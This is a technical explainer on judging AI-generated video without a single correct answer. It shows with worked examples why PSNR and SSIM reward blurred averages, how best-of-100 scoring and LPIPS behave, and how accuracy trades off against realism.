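# Judging generated video without a correct answer: why reference-free evaluation is needed, and what PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FVD miss

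## What does it mean to judge a video that has no single correct version?

A video generation model is a neural network that produces a sequence of images, or frames, from a specification of what they should contain. The specification is often a sentence of text, but it can also be a first frame, earlier video to continue, a soundtrack, a camera path, or a series of actions such as the commands sent to a robot arm. Evaluating generated video means deciding how good the frames are, and researchers do much of this with automatic scores called metrics. Four of the best known are PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), SSIM (the structural similarity index), LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) and FVD (Fréchet video distance). The first three compare a generated video with one particular real video, while FVD compares a collection of generated videos with a collection of real ones. Whether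 either comparison makes sense depends mainly on whether the task has a right answer.

Current products show how little of a video the user specifies. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes a model that accepts images, audio, video and text in combination. The technical page for one version, Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, lists the output as 3 to 10 seconds of video at 24 frames per second, or up to 240 frames. In November 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a successor that makes 15-second clips. At the common 1080p resolution, a frame has about two million pixels, so a six-word prompt such as "a dog running on a beach" can produce a ten-second clip with roughly half a billion pixels.

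Whatever the prompt leaves out must come from the model's training and from chance. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a clean video. *Image-to-Video Diffusion* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the output as a sample from a conditional probability distribution. The image, text and controls make some videos more likely than others, and each run draws one video from that distribution. A number called the seed determines the noise, so changing the seed while keeping the prompt produces a different dog, or the same sort of dog on a different beach. *Uncertainty DMD* (Duan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows 19 videos made from 19 seeds under one setup to illustrate how much such runs differ. The paper studies generators that build a video in chunks, and notes that in the opening chunk the scene layout, the subject's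 pose, the viewpoint and the first movement come only from the prompt and the noise.

### How far the input fixes the output

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) defines a generation task by the information that is fixed before synthesis begins. This definition suggests a rough ordering of tasks by how much of the video the input determines, from nearly everything to very little.

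Video compression has one correct output, the original recording. If someone films a dog on a beach, a codec compresses the recording into a smaller file, and a decoder rebuilds it. Restoration is less clear-cut. Its input is a noisy, blurred or low-resolution copy, and the task is to recover the original. An original existed, but the damaged copy may no longer hold the detail of the dog's fur, in which case several sharp versions fit it equally well.

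Predicting the next frames allows even more acceptable versions. Given the first second of the recording, a model has to continue it, and the dog may keep running, swerve after a gull or stop. Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018) noted in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, the paper that introduced FVD, that one set of opening frames can have many possible futures, because causes outside the picture also act on the scene. The range of futures widens the further ahead the model must predict. A twentieth of a second later the dog is almost where it was, while ten seconds later it could be anywhere on the beach or out of shot. Prediction methods differ in how much of this range they allow for. Ming, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Future Frame Synthesis*, sort the algorithms by how much randomness they use, from deterministic ones that fit a fixed set of target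 frames to generative ones that aim for any plausible, coherent continuation.

Animating an image starts from a single photograph, which fixes the animal's breed, the light and the shape of the shore but leaves the gait, the waves and the camera movement open. Text-to-video leaves all six open. *Anchored Video Generation* (2025) describes a system that first makes an image from the text and then animates it, tested with 25 videos per prompt. The measured diversity of the 25 videos fell sharply when the image stayed the same and only the video model's seed changed.

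The order is approximate, and some tasks belong in two places. If a model is told to turn the dog in an existing clip brown, it can choose the shade, but the sea behind the dog should stay exactly the same. Wu and colleagues describe editing benchmarks that score the requested change separately from the preservation of everything else. *Kepler4D* (2026), a paper on controllable prediction of future video, similarly notes that similarity to the recorded footage cannot establish whether an edited, alternative motion is correct. Even compression is now partly open-ended. *Perceptual Refinement of an End-to-End Video Streaming Pipeline via Generative AI Layers* (2026) covers systems in which a generative model fills in detail after transmission, which may produce fur that looks real but is slightly out of place.

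In text-to-video generation, a good output can differ from any recorded video in every pixel. Suppose the recording shows a black labrador crossing from left to right at noon, and the generator, given only the caption "a dog running on a beach", produces a terrier running towards the camera at dusk. The terrier video also fits the caption. Even a second real take of the same labrador on the same beach, filmed half a stride later, would differ from the first in the positions of the legs, the wave and the shadow. The distance from one recording therefore largely measures how far the output departs from details that the generator was never given.

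### Three kinds of evidence

A judge can compare a generated video with one particular real or target video, here called a reference video, or compare many generated videos with many real ones, a reference set. A judge can also use neither and look only at the generated video and its instructions. Allen, Doersch and colleagues (2025) sort existing metrics into the same three groups in *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos*.

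Full-reference metrics require a reference video for every generated video. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are metrics of this kind, and they compare the two videos frame by frame. PSNR compares pixel values, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares the responses of a neural network. These metrics are suited to measuring how far an output departs from a given sequence, which is what a codec engineer needs to know.

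A distribution distance compares a collection of generated videos with a reference set of real ones. It summarises each collection statistically, using features extracted by a trained network, and measures how far apart the two summaries are. FVD is the standard example. No generated video needs a matching real one, but somebody has to choose the reference set, and the same generator would score differently against professional surfing footage than against shaky phone clips. Allen and colleagues add that the natural choice, the model's training data, is not always available to outsiders. A plain distribution distance also doesn't measure whether each video matches its prompt. If a generator gave a running dog to the user who wanted a sleeping cat, and the cat to the user who wanted the dog, the score would be the same as if it had given each user the right video, because the collection would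 be the same.

Reference-free evaluation uses only the generated video and its instructions. In the strict sense used here, it excludes a reference set as well as a reference video. A person who watches the clip and decides whether it shows a dog running on a beach is doing this kind of evaluation, and so is a program that tests whether the dog keeps its shape from one frame to the next. Real examples still have an indirect influence, because the person has seen dogs before and the program probably relies on a network trained on real footage. Allen and colleagues, for example, train a network to reconstruct the paths that points follow in real videos. One of their proposed scores treats poor reconstruction in a new video as a sign of unnatural movement, and computing it requires only that video.

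Other writers draw these lines differently, and the literature uses "reference-free" loosely. The term is most likely to mislead when applied to FVD. Unterthiner and colleagues presented FVD as usable where no ground-truth sequences exist, such as when a generator starts from noise and has no particular video to match. *VideoCanvas* (2025), a paper on completing partly specified videos, lists FVD under reference-based fidelity and omits it for tasks without ground truth. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025), on human motion in generated video, likewise groups it with "distribution and reference based metrics". The two descriptions conflict only if "ground truth" means the same thing in both. FVD does not need a matching video, but it does need a reference set, so it is not strictly reference-free.

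### What a judge may care about

"Good" covers several separate qualities, and a video can have one without another. Frame quality is whether each image, taken by itself, is sharp, well lit and free of smears, and whether the dog in it looks like a dog. Temporal consistency is whether objects, appearance and motion stay coherent from frame to frame, so that the dog keeps its collar and its four legs. Allen and colleagues show that either quality can fail while the other holds. In one of their examples, the objects look wrong but move plausibly. In another, a pair of hands looks realistic in any single frame, but the fingers morph and vanish between frames.

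Prompt adherence is whether the video shows what the prompt describes. If the prompt calls for a running dog, a flawless clip of a dog asleep on the sand fails. So does a sharp photograph of a dog repeated for 240 frames, even though its frame quality and consistency would be hard to fault. Physical plausibility is whether the events could happen. A video of a dog gliding an inch above the sand fails even if the dog's shape stays perfectly consistent, as does one where a splash rises before the paw reaches the water.

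Variety is a different kind of quality because it belongs to a set of videos rather than to a single one. One video of a labrador can't show whether the generator would have produced the same labrador from every other seed. Duan and colleagues describe this failure in generators that use fewer refinement steps to run faster. Each video can still look plausible, but different runs produce nearly the same one. To detect this, an evaluator has to draw repeated samples from one prompt and measure how much they differ, because videos from different prompts would differ anyway. Variety is desirable only where the input leaves something open. A video decoder, for example, should return the same dog every time.

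There is no agreed list of qualities to judge in a generated video. Unterthiner and colleagues set out to measure visual quality, temporal coherence and diversity, but not prompt adherence, because their models took no text. Allen and colleagues had people rate consistency, interactions between objects, realism and speed. Wang and colleagues count 16 dimensions in VBench, a widely used suite of tests. How much each quality matters also depends on the task. For example, an edit fails if it ruins the original background, a problem that doesn't arise in text-to-video generation because there is no original to preserve.

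### What it means to validate a metric

Someone has to check that a metric measures what its users think it measures. Researchers rely mainly on three checks, and Unterthiner and colleagues used all three for FVD.

One way to test a metric is to corrupt real videos by a known amount and check whether the score worsens as the damage increases. Unterthiner and colleagues damaged individual frames with black rectangles, blur and two kinds of noise. They also disrupted the order of events by swapping frames, interleaving frames from different videos and switching from one video to another partway through. They applied each type of damage at up to six strengths, so they could check whether the scores ranked the videos by how damaged they were. This test needs no human opinion, because a video with twenty swapped pairs of frames is more disordered than one with four. But generators seldom fail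 by swapping frames, so a metric may respond well to artificial damage and still miss an error such as an animal with a fifth leg.

Another check is how often a metric agrees with human choices. In the FVD study, raters saw two videos from different models and picked the better one or called them equal, and a third rater came in when the first two disagreed. The metric's agreement is the share of pairs on which it ranks the same video higher as the raters do. This share should be compared with how often raters agree with one another. Matching people 75% of the time is close to human-level agreement if people match each other 80% of the time, but well below it if they always agree. The wording of the question matters too. "Which looks better?" gives only an overall impression, whereas the separate ratings that Allen and colleagues collected can show that a metric correlates with people's ratings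 of consistency but not with their ratings of realism.

The remaining check is whether a metric ranks models correctly, which is what most users want from it. The result can depend on which models are compared, since almost any score will separate a very good generator from a very bad one. Unterthiner and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of test. In the first, they chose ten models spread evenly across a metric's range and compared its ranking with raters' preferences. In the second, they chose ten models with nearly identical scores on a metric and checked whether people could still tell them apart. They also had raters compare models whose FVD scores differed by set amounts, from 10 points to 500, to find how large a gap must be before people notice it. Such tests usually treat human judgments as the correct ranking, so any errors in those judgments affect the assessment of the metric.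 A metric can also rank models well but be unreliable for single clips, because its errors on individual videos may cancel out over hundreds of them.

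## What do PSNR and SSIM measure, and why do they favour blur?

PSNR starts from the simplest way to compare two images, which is to subtract one from the other pixel by pixel. Squaring the differences stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out, and the average of the squares is the mean squared error, or MSE. For a generated frame $x$ and a reference frame $y$ with $N$ pixel values each,

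$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 255 in ordinary 8-bit images, or 1 if black is 0 and white is 1. The logarithm gives PSNR in decibels (dB), and a higher PSNR is better. Halving the mean squared error adds 3 dB, cutting it to a tenth adds 10 dB, and two identical frames have an infinite PSNR. To score a video, an evaluator computes the PSNR of each frame against the frame at the same position in the reference video and averages the results.

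### A ball that may go left or right

Suppose a model is given a frame showing a white ball on a black background and has to predict a later frame. The ball covers 1% of the picture and is equally likely to move left or right, far enough that the two possible positions don't overlap. In the recording, it moves left.

| Predicted frame | Error when the ball went left | PSNR | Average error over both outcomes |
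|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp ball on the right | 0.02 | 17 dB | 0.01 |
| No ball | 0.01 | 20 dB | 0.01 |
| Two half-bright balls | 0.005 | 23 dB | 0.005 |

With the sharp ball on the right, 1% of the frame is white where it should be black and another 1% is black where it should be white, so the error is 0.02. The empty frame is wrong only where the ball is missing, so its error is 0.01. With two half-bright balls, 2% of the pixels are wrong by 0.5 each, and since 0.5 squared is 0.25, the error is only 0.005. One ball can't be in two places at half brightness, but this frame's PSNR is 6 dB higher than that of the sharp ball on the right, which could easily have happened.

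A model that always picks one direction has an error of 0 in half the tests and 0.02 in the other half. Its average error is 0.01, twice that of the half-bright picture.

If an evaluator averages decibels instead of errors, the result is less clear-cut, because a few near-perfect predictions can raise the mean. A sharp model that gets 17 dB when wrong would outscore the half-bright picture if it got more than 29 dB when right. With eight possible directions instead of two, it would need about 46 dB when right.

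### Why the best guess is an average

The half-bright picture is the best possible answer under squared error. Take a single pixel, and let $Y$ be its value in the future that actually happens. Let $m$ be the average of $Y$ over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and let $g$ be the model's guess. The expected error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-Y)^2\big] = (g-m)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-m)^2\big]$$

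The first part is zero only when the guess equals $m$, and the second part is the variance of the pixel, which no guess can change. Since this holds for every pixel, the frame with the lowest expected error is the pixel-by-pixel average of all possible frames. That average would show the ball as two half-bright copies, and a running dog whose legs could be in many positions as a smear.

The factor of two in the ball example also holds in general. A perfect generator would produce each future as often as it occurs in the world. Its output and the recording would then be independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared difference between them would be twice the variance. The blurred average's expected squared error equals the variance, which is half as much, however many futures there are.

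The same thing happens in image restoration. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, point out that an average of valid images may not be a valid image. They added noise to pictures of handwritten digits and computed the restoration with the lowest expected squared error. It was blurry, although the originals contained only two pixel values. The paper also proves that accuracy and realism conflict for every distance measure, not just squared error.

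Using absolute error instead of squared error reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, note that the best guess is then the median of the possible values. If the ball can go in eight directions, each pixel is black in at least seven of the eight futures, so the median picture has no ball.

### What SSIM adds

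Wang, Bovik and colleagues developed SSIM because they were dissatisfied with squared error. In *Image Quality Assessment* (2004), they damaged a photograph of a boat in five ways, adjusting each so that the MSE was about 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). The five pictures differ greatly in how good they look. The paper attributes this to people looking for structure in a scene, which blur destroys but a change in overall brightness leaves intact.

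SSIM therefore compares brightness, contrast and pattern separately, within small windows. In each window, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the mean pixel values of the two images, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, which is positive when the two images get lighter and darker in the same places. The luminance, contrast and structure terms are

$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1} \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2} \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

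and SSIM is their product. The constants prevent division by nearly zero in dark or flat areas. Wang, Bovik and colleagues set $C_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of pixel values, such as 255. With $C_3=C_2/2$, the contrast and structure terms merge and the product simplifies to

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = l \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

The 11-by-11-pixel window is weighted towards its centre and slides across the image one pixel at a time. The frame's score is the mean over all window positions, and the video's score is the mean over all frames. Identical images score 1, unrelated patterns score near 0, and a reversed pattern gives a negative score.

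The brightened boat picture has an SSIM of 0.99 and the blurred one 0.71, even though their PSNR is the same. SSIM also tracked viewers' ratings of 344 compressed images better than PSNR did. So SSIM does penalise blur when the picture content stays in place.

How far SSIM departs from squared error is disputed. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) shows that the luminance term depends almost entirely on the relative change in brightness, in line with Weber's law, which describes how people notice differences. But *Understanding SSIM* (2020) argues that Weber's law applies to a stimulus seen against its own background, not to a comparison between two separate images. It also reviews earlier work that derived PSNR as a function of a simplified SSIM. For images of similar brightness, the relation is nearly linear over the middle of the SSIM range.

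### When the content moves

The 2004 definition of SSIM assumes that the two images "have been aligned with each other". That assumption holds for a codec, which normally keeps everything in place. It may not hold for generated video, because a generator can put a wave or a tuft of fur somewhere other than where the camera recorded it.

In an extreme case, *Understanding SSIM* compares a checkerboard of single black and white pixels with its inverse, which is the same board shifted by one pixel. From a normal viewing distance, both can look like the same even grey. But SSIM is -0.9964, the lowest value the structure term can reach, and PSNR is 0 dB because every pixel is wrong by the full range. Shifts also affect coarser patterns, such as stripes that repeat every four pixels. Shifting these by one pixel removes nearly all the correlation between the images, and shifting them by two reverses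 the pattern.

*Understanding SSIM* mentions a variant, CW-SSIM, that tolerates small shifts and rotations, but adds that this tolerance is unwelcome in rendered graphics, where a game designer usually wants an edge exactly where the design puts it. Tolerating small shifts also wouldn't help when the ball has rolled to the other side of the frame.

Whether SSIM also favours the average of all futures depends on the content. In the ball example, if we ignore the windows that straddle the edge of a ball, the sharp wrong guess scores 0.98, the two half-bright balls 0.988 and the empty frame 0.99. The half-bright picture loses its lead because SSIM is very sensitive to errors near black, so a faint ball in the wrong place lowers the score almost as much as a bright one. But a sharp guess averages only 0.99 over both outcomes, no better than the empty frame.

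SSIM favours blur again when the uncertain content is texture, such as ripples on the sea. Suppose there are two equally likely ripple patterns with the same brightness and contrast but no correlation with each other. If we ignore SSIM's small constants, a model that outputs one pattern scores 1 or 0, an average of 0.5, while an equal blend of the two scores 0.67 whichever pattern occurs. With eight such patterns, outputting one scores 0.125 on average and blending them all equally scores 0.22. The blend keeps some correlation with every pattern, and this raises the score more than the lost contrast lowers it.

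### What the average over frames leaves out

Both metrics score each frame separately and then average the results. If $q$ is the score for a pair of frames and the video has $T$ frames, the total is

$$Q = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t, y_t)$$

Shuffling the frames of the generated and reference videos in the same way changes only the order in which the per-frame scores are added, so the overall score stays the same. The score does change if only the generated video is shuffled, because its frames are then compared with the wrong reference frames. PSNR and SSIM therefore measure how each frame differs from its matching reference frame, but they don't compare a frame with the one before it.

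PSNR can miss flicker. Suppose one video is slightly too bright in every frame, while another alternates between too bright and too dark by the same amount. Each frame has the same squared error, so both videos have the same PSNR, but only the second one flickers. Unterthiner and colleagues wrote when testing FVD that common image-based metrics "were not designed to detect temporal noise". There are exceptions, such as 3D-SSIM, which applies the SSIM formula to blocks that span several frames.

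### How video prediction ran into the problem

Researchers who trained networks to predict the next frames of a video encountered the bias towards blur in training before they saw it in evaluation. They usually trained the networks to minimise squared error, so the networks learned to predict an average of the possible next frames, and the predictions became blurrier the further ahead they went.

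Mathieu and colleagues tried two other training objectives. One compares the jumps in brightness between neighbouring pixels in the predicted and true frames, which penalises soft edges. The other is adversarial. A second network learns to distinguish real continuations from predicted ones, while the predictor learns to produce continuations that the second network classifies as real. An average of two futures doesn't occur in real footage, so the second network can detect it easily.

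They tested the models on 378 clips of human actions, scoring only the moving parts of the picture. For the first predicted frame, the model trained on squared error reached 27.6 dB. The model trained on both new objectives plus squared or absolute error reached 31.5 dB, though it had also received extra training on larger image patches. The sharper predictions scored higher here, the reverse of what the ball example suggests. There is little uncertainty about the next frame, so a blurred guess has little advantage, and a trained network only approximates the ideal average.

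In the same test, simply repeating the last input frame scored 28.6 dB, higher than the model trained on squared error. The gap was wider for the second predicted frame, where repetition scored 26.3 dB and the model scored 22.5 dB.

A similar pattern appears in *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robot videos generated from a starting image and an instruction. The commercial generator Kling came third of nine models on both PSNR and SSIM but last on understanding the instruction. In the paper's illustrated example, Kling's video stays static and doesn't carry out the task. One example can't establish why Kling scored as it did, but a static video does avoid moving anything to the wrong place.

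Adversarial training made predictions sharper but not varied. Mathieu and colleagues fed random noise into their network and saw no difference. *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues, 2017) introduced SV2P, a model built around latent variables. These are random numbers that stand for whatever the opening frames don't reveal, such as the weight of a toy that a robot is about to push. During training, a second network takes in the whole video, including the future frames, and encodes the missing information in these numbers. A penalty keeps the numbers close to a standard random distribution, so at test time the model can draw new ones from that distribution and generate a different future from each draw.

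"Stochastic Variational Video Prediction" demonstrates the effect with a toy dataset in which a shape moves from the centre in one of eight directions. A model without latent variables, trained on squared error, predicted the average of all eight. SV2P, the paper's latent-variable model, usually picked one direction, and another sample could give a different direction, although some samples still mixed several futures.

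### Reporting the best of 100 samples

A model that produces many possible futures scores poorly when an evaluator compares just one of them with the recorded video. Babaeizadeh and colleagues therefore drew 100 predictions for each test clip and reported the one with the highest PSNR. They argued that this tests whether the true outcome lies within the model's range of predictions. *Stochastic Latent Residual Video Prediction* (2020) called this the "common approach" and also used 100 samples.

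Best-of-N scoring removes blur's advantage in the ball example. A model that sends a sharp ball left or right at random has a 75% chance of including the correct direction in two samples and a 99.9% chance in ten. When it does, its best sample is nearly perfect, while the model that always draws two half-bright balls stays at 23 dB. Noise alone doesn't bring the same benefit. Babaeizadeh and colleagues also gave a rival model 100 attempts, and its noisier predictions still scored lower than SV2P's.

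This fix works only when there are few possible futures. If the ball turns left or right at ten successive moments, it has 1,024 possible paths, and 100 random samples include the correct path in only about 9% of tests. Blurred predictions then score better again, because they partly match every path.

*Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found this preference for blur in practice. On videos of a robot arm moving at random among objects, the SV2P model had the highest PSNR under best-of-100 scoring, although its images were blurry and did poorly when people tried to tell real videos from generated ones. When Lee and colleagues trained versions of their own models on squared error and on absolute error, the squared-error versions generally did better on PSNR and SSIM, while the absolute-error versions did better on a comparison of neural-network features.

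In *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that PSNR and SSIM are still common in tests of robot world models, and warn that these metrics "can favor blurred averages over sharp but uncertain futures".

Best-of-N scoring also discards the other 99 samples. Suppose 95% of a model's outputs are garbage, and half of the rest show the ball going the right way. At least one of 100 samples will then be good and correct in about 92% of tests, so the model can get an excellent score even though someone who asks for one video will nearly always get a bad or incorrect one. That person can't use the same method to pick the best of many samples, because it requires the recording. The score also doesn't measure how often the model produces each outcome. If real balls go left and right equally often, a model that sends the ball left nine times in ten will still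 almost certainly include both directions among 100 samples.

Averaging the PSNR of all 100 samples would bring back the original problem, because a good video can have a low score. In one test by Babaeizadeh and colleagues, the lowest-scoring of the 100 predictions showed an actor spinning in his chair, and they judged its quality to be relatively high. They advised using best-of-100 scores only alongside visual inspection of the predictions. Lee and colleagues measured three things separately: how often generated videos fooled people, how much random samples differed from one another, and how close the best sample came to the recording. On the robot videos, a purely adversarial version of their model fooled people most often. Its samples were less varied than those of the version that also used latent variables, and its best samples were further from the recording.

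## Would a more human-like distance to the reference solve the problem?

PSNR and SSIM can both score a blurred frame above a sharp one that most viewers would prefer. One response is to keep the reference video but measure the distance to it in a way that matches what people see. LPIPS, the best-known attempt, comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018). It builds on the discovery in image synthesis that networks trained to recognise objects also produce features useful for comparing pictures.

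### How LPIPS compares two frames

LPIPS starts from a network already trained for another task, usually sorting photographs into categories. The original versions use one of three such networks, AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet. Each passes an image through a series of layers. A layer outputs a grid covering the image, and each grid position holds one number for every pattern the layer responds to. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger shapes.

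To compare a generated frame $x$ with a reference frame $y$, an evaluator runs both through the network and collects these lists from several layers. The next step scales each list to length one, so that only the mix of responses counts and not their overall strength. The program then subtracts one frame's list from the other's at the same position, multiplies each difference by a weight, squares the results and adds them up. It averages these totals over all positions in a layer and sums the averages over the layers:

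$$d(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p=1}^{N_l}\big\|\,w_l\odot\big(\hat f^{\,l}_p(x)-\hat f^{\,l}_p(y)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat f^{\,l}_p$ is the scaled list at position $p$ of layer $l$, $N_l$ is the number of positions in that layer, $w_l$ holds the weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Identical frames score 0, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a layer responds to only two patterns, and at one position the reference gives responses of 3 and 4. A generated frame with responses of 6 and 8 has them in the same proportion, so both pairs scale to 0.6 and 0.8 and the difference is zero. A frame with responses of 4 and 3 scales to 0.8 and 0.6. With both weights at 1, the squared differences add 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 to that layer's total before averaging.

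### How closely LPIPS agrees with people

Zhang and colleagues set the weights using 484,000 human judgments. In each one, a person saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a picture with two altered versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. About 350,000 judgments concerned patches that the researchers had corrupted with blur, noise, compression, shifts and the artefacts of small neural networks. The other 134,500 concerned the output of real software for enlarging images, deblurring video, colouring photographs and filling in missing frames. People spent about three seconds on each choice. The small patches kept their attention on texture, colour and edges, whereas in a whole picture the meaning of the scene can affect which version seems closer.

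The main calibration keeps the network fixed and adjusts only the weights, 1,152 in the AlexNet version, until the two distances predict people's choices as well as possible. No weight can be negative, since a bigger difference in a feature shouldn't reduce the distance between two patches. About half of the weights in the AlexNet version ended up at zero. The researchers fitted the weights on the deliberately corrupted patches and kept the output of real software for testing.

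The table shows how often several judges agreed with people's choices, overall and in the two tests that used video frames. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Judge | All tests | Filling in frames | Deblurring video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9% | 68.6% | 67.1% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, calibrated) | 69.8% | 63.2% | 61.2% |
| AlexNet features, equal weights | 68.9% | 62.7% | 60.7% |
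| Untrained network | 64.3% | 57.2% | 59.5% |
| Squared error | 63.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 57.7% | 58.6% |

Overall, LPIPS closes about 60% of the gap between squared error and another person in agreement with human judgments. Most of that gain comes from the network's earlier training on photographs, because training on human judgments adds less than one point over the equal-weight version. On video deblurring, LPIPS is only three points better than squared error.

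A metric can score higher than the human figure. If four out of five people choose the same patch, two people picked at random will agree 68% of the time, but a metric that always matches the majority will score 80%. Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla (2024), in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice*, object that percentage agreement also reduces each metric's result to a yes or no, so a near-tie counts the same as a unanimous vote. They modelled how votes split at each pair of distances and measured how probable the model made the actual votes. LPIPS still did best of the six distances they tried. On a separate set of compressed images, which were much larger than the patches, LPIPS agreed with people 73% of the time, SSIM 56% and squared error 53%. The gap may be overstated, since Hepburn and colleagues think more data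 could improve the fit for the older metrics.

LPIPS was meant to correct earlier metrics' tolerance of blur, and the evidence suggests that network features do this. Zhang and colleagues looked for patches that were close to the original by SSIM but far from it by a network's features, and the patches they found generally contained blur.

### What a better distance still leaves out

LPIPS measures how similar two frames are, not how good either one is. Zhang and colleagues call their data a similarity dataset, not a quality dataset. If the reference shows a black labrador at noon, a flawless picture of a terrier at dusk will get a poor score, and people comparing the two pictures would also call them different.

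Even within one scene, LPIPS can depend too much on exact position. *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares a photograph of grass with a heavily compressed copy and with a fresh sample of the same grass. People preferred the fresh sample, but PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all rated the compressed copy higher because its blades of grass were still in the same places as in the original.

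LPIPS can also give too little weight to position. *AIM 2020 Challenge on Video Temporal Super-Resolution* (2020) describes a competition to fill in missing video frames. The team with the best LPIPS score had a lower PSNR than another team, and the organisers noticed that LPIPS didn't measure how accurately a frame lined up with the true one. They warned that a sequence with a better LPIPS score might look less natural, even if its individual frames were realistic. A viewer doesn't care where each blade of grass is, but if a running dog is a few pixels behind in every other frame, it will seem to stutter. LPIPS scores each frame separately, so it can't distinguish a harmless displacement from one that spoils the movement.

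Several later metrics address these faults. The grass problem led Ding and colleagues to develop DISTS, which also uses the VGG network. For each feature map, DISTS compares the two images' averages, which describe texture, and measures the correlation between their maps, which describes structure. They fitted its weights to human quality ratings while also requiring two crops of the same texture to score as similar. In a test where ten people ranked 15 versions of each of ten textures, DISTS had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the human rankings, compared with 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM. On the patches used to test LPIPS, DISTS and LPIPS were nearly equal, at 68.9% and 69.2% agreement with human judgments.

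Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argue in *DreamSim* that earlier metrics respond to colours and textures but miss layout, the poses of objects and what the picture shows, so they collected human judgments on images that are alike in these broader ways. Their metric, DreamSim, compares whole images and is therefore closer to everyday ideas of similarity. But a prompt such as "a dog running on a beach" leaves the dog's pose and the layout open, so a metric that measures pose and layout more accurately also picks up more differences that don't matter.

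FloLPIPS extends LPIPS to account for motion. It estimates optical flow, which is how far each point moves between frames, and weights the LPIPS differences by the amount of flow, as *Time-adaptive Video Frame Interpolation based on Residual Diffusion* (2025) explains. The survey *AceVFI* (2025) lists it among the metrics for frame interpolation, the task of filling in frames between existing ones. *A Perceptual Quality Metric for Video Frame Interpolation* (2022) trains a network on 25,887 video triplets to compare entire clips. *SPEED* (2026), an interpolation system, still used LPIPS and FloLPIPS as its quality metrics. Frame interpolation has a true middle frame to compare against, and all these successors except DreamSim were designed for cases where the two pictures or clips should show the same content.

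### Accuracy and realism as separate goals

Blau and Michaeli proved, for image restoration, that closeness to the original would not reliably measure realism even if a metric matched human judgments of similarity perfectly. A restoration method takes a damaged version $Y$ of an original image $X$ and produces an output $\hat X$. Different originals can lead to the same $Y$, so the method can't always identify the correct one.

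Distortion is the average distance between outputs and their originals, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]$. The distance $\Delta$ can be squared error, LPIPS or any other non-negative measure that is zero for identical images. Realism depends on how far the distribution of outputs, $p_{\hat X}$, is from the distribution of real images, $p_X$, so it doesn't require pairing each output with its original. A method that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would have perfect realism but very high distortion.

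Blau and Michaeli connect this definition to a simple experiment. An observer sees an image that is equally likely to be real or an output, and has to say which. The best possible observer is right with probability

$$p_{\text{success}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_X,p_{\hat X})$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. Perfect realism therefore means that even an ideal observer can only guess.

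The best realism available at each level of distortion is

$$P(D)=\min\big\{\,d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\;:\;\text{average distortion}\le D\,\big\}$$

where $d$ measures the gap between the two distributions.

The minimum covers every possible method, including ones that choose their outputs at random. A lower $P$ means more realistic outputs.

### The smallest example

Suppose the original is a single number, either +1 or -1 with equal chance, and the input gives no clue which. This simplifies the example of the ball that may go left or right to one pixel. The table shows four ways to guess.

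| Guess | Mean squared error | Best observer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0 half the time, otherwise +1 or -1 at random | 1.5 | 75% |
| Always +1 | 2 | 75% |
| +1 or -1 at random | 2 | 50% |

If the true value is equally likely to be +1 or -1, guessing 0 always gives a squared error of 1, but an observer can spot it every time because 0 is never a real value. Choosing randomly between +1 and -1 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average is 2, but the outputs are indistinguishable from real values. Always guessing +1 also gives an average squared error of 2, and it is less realistic because a real collection would also contain -1.

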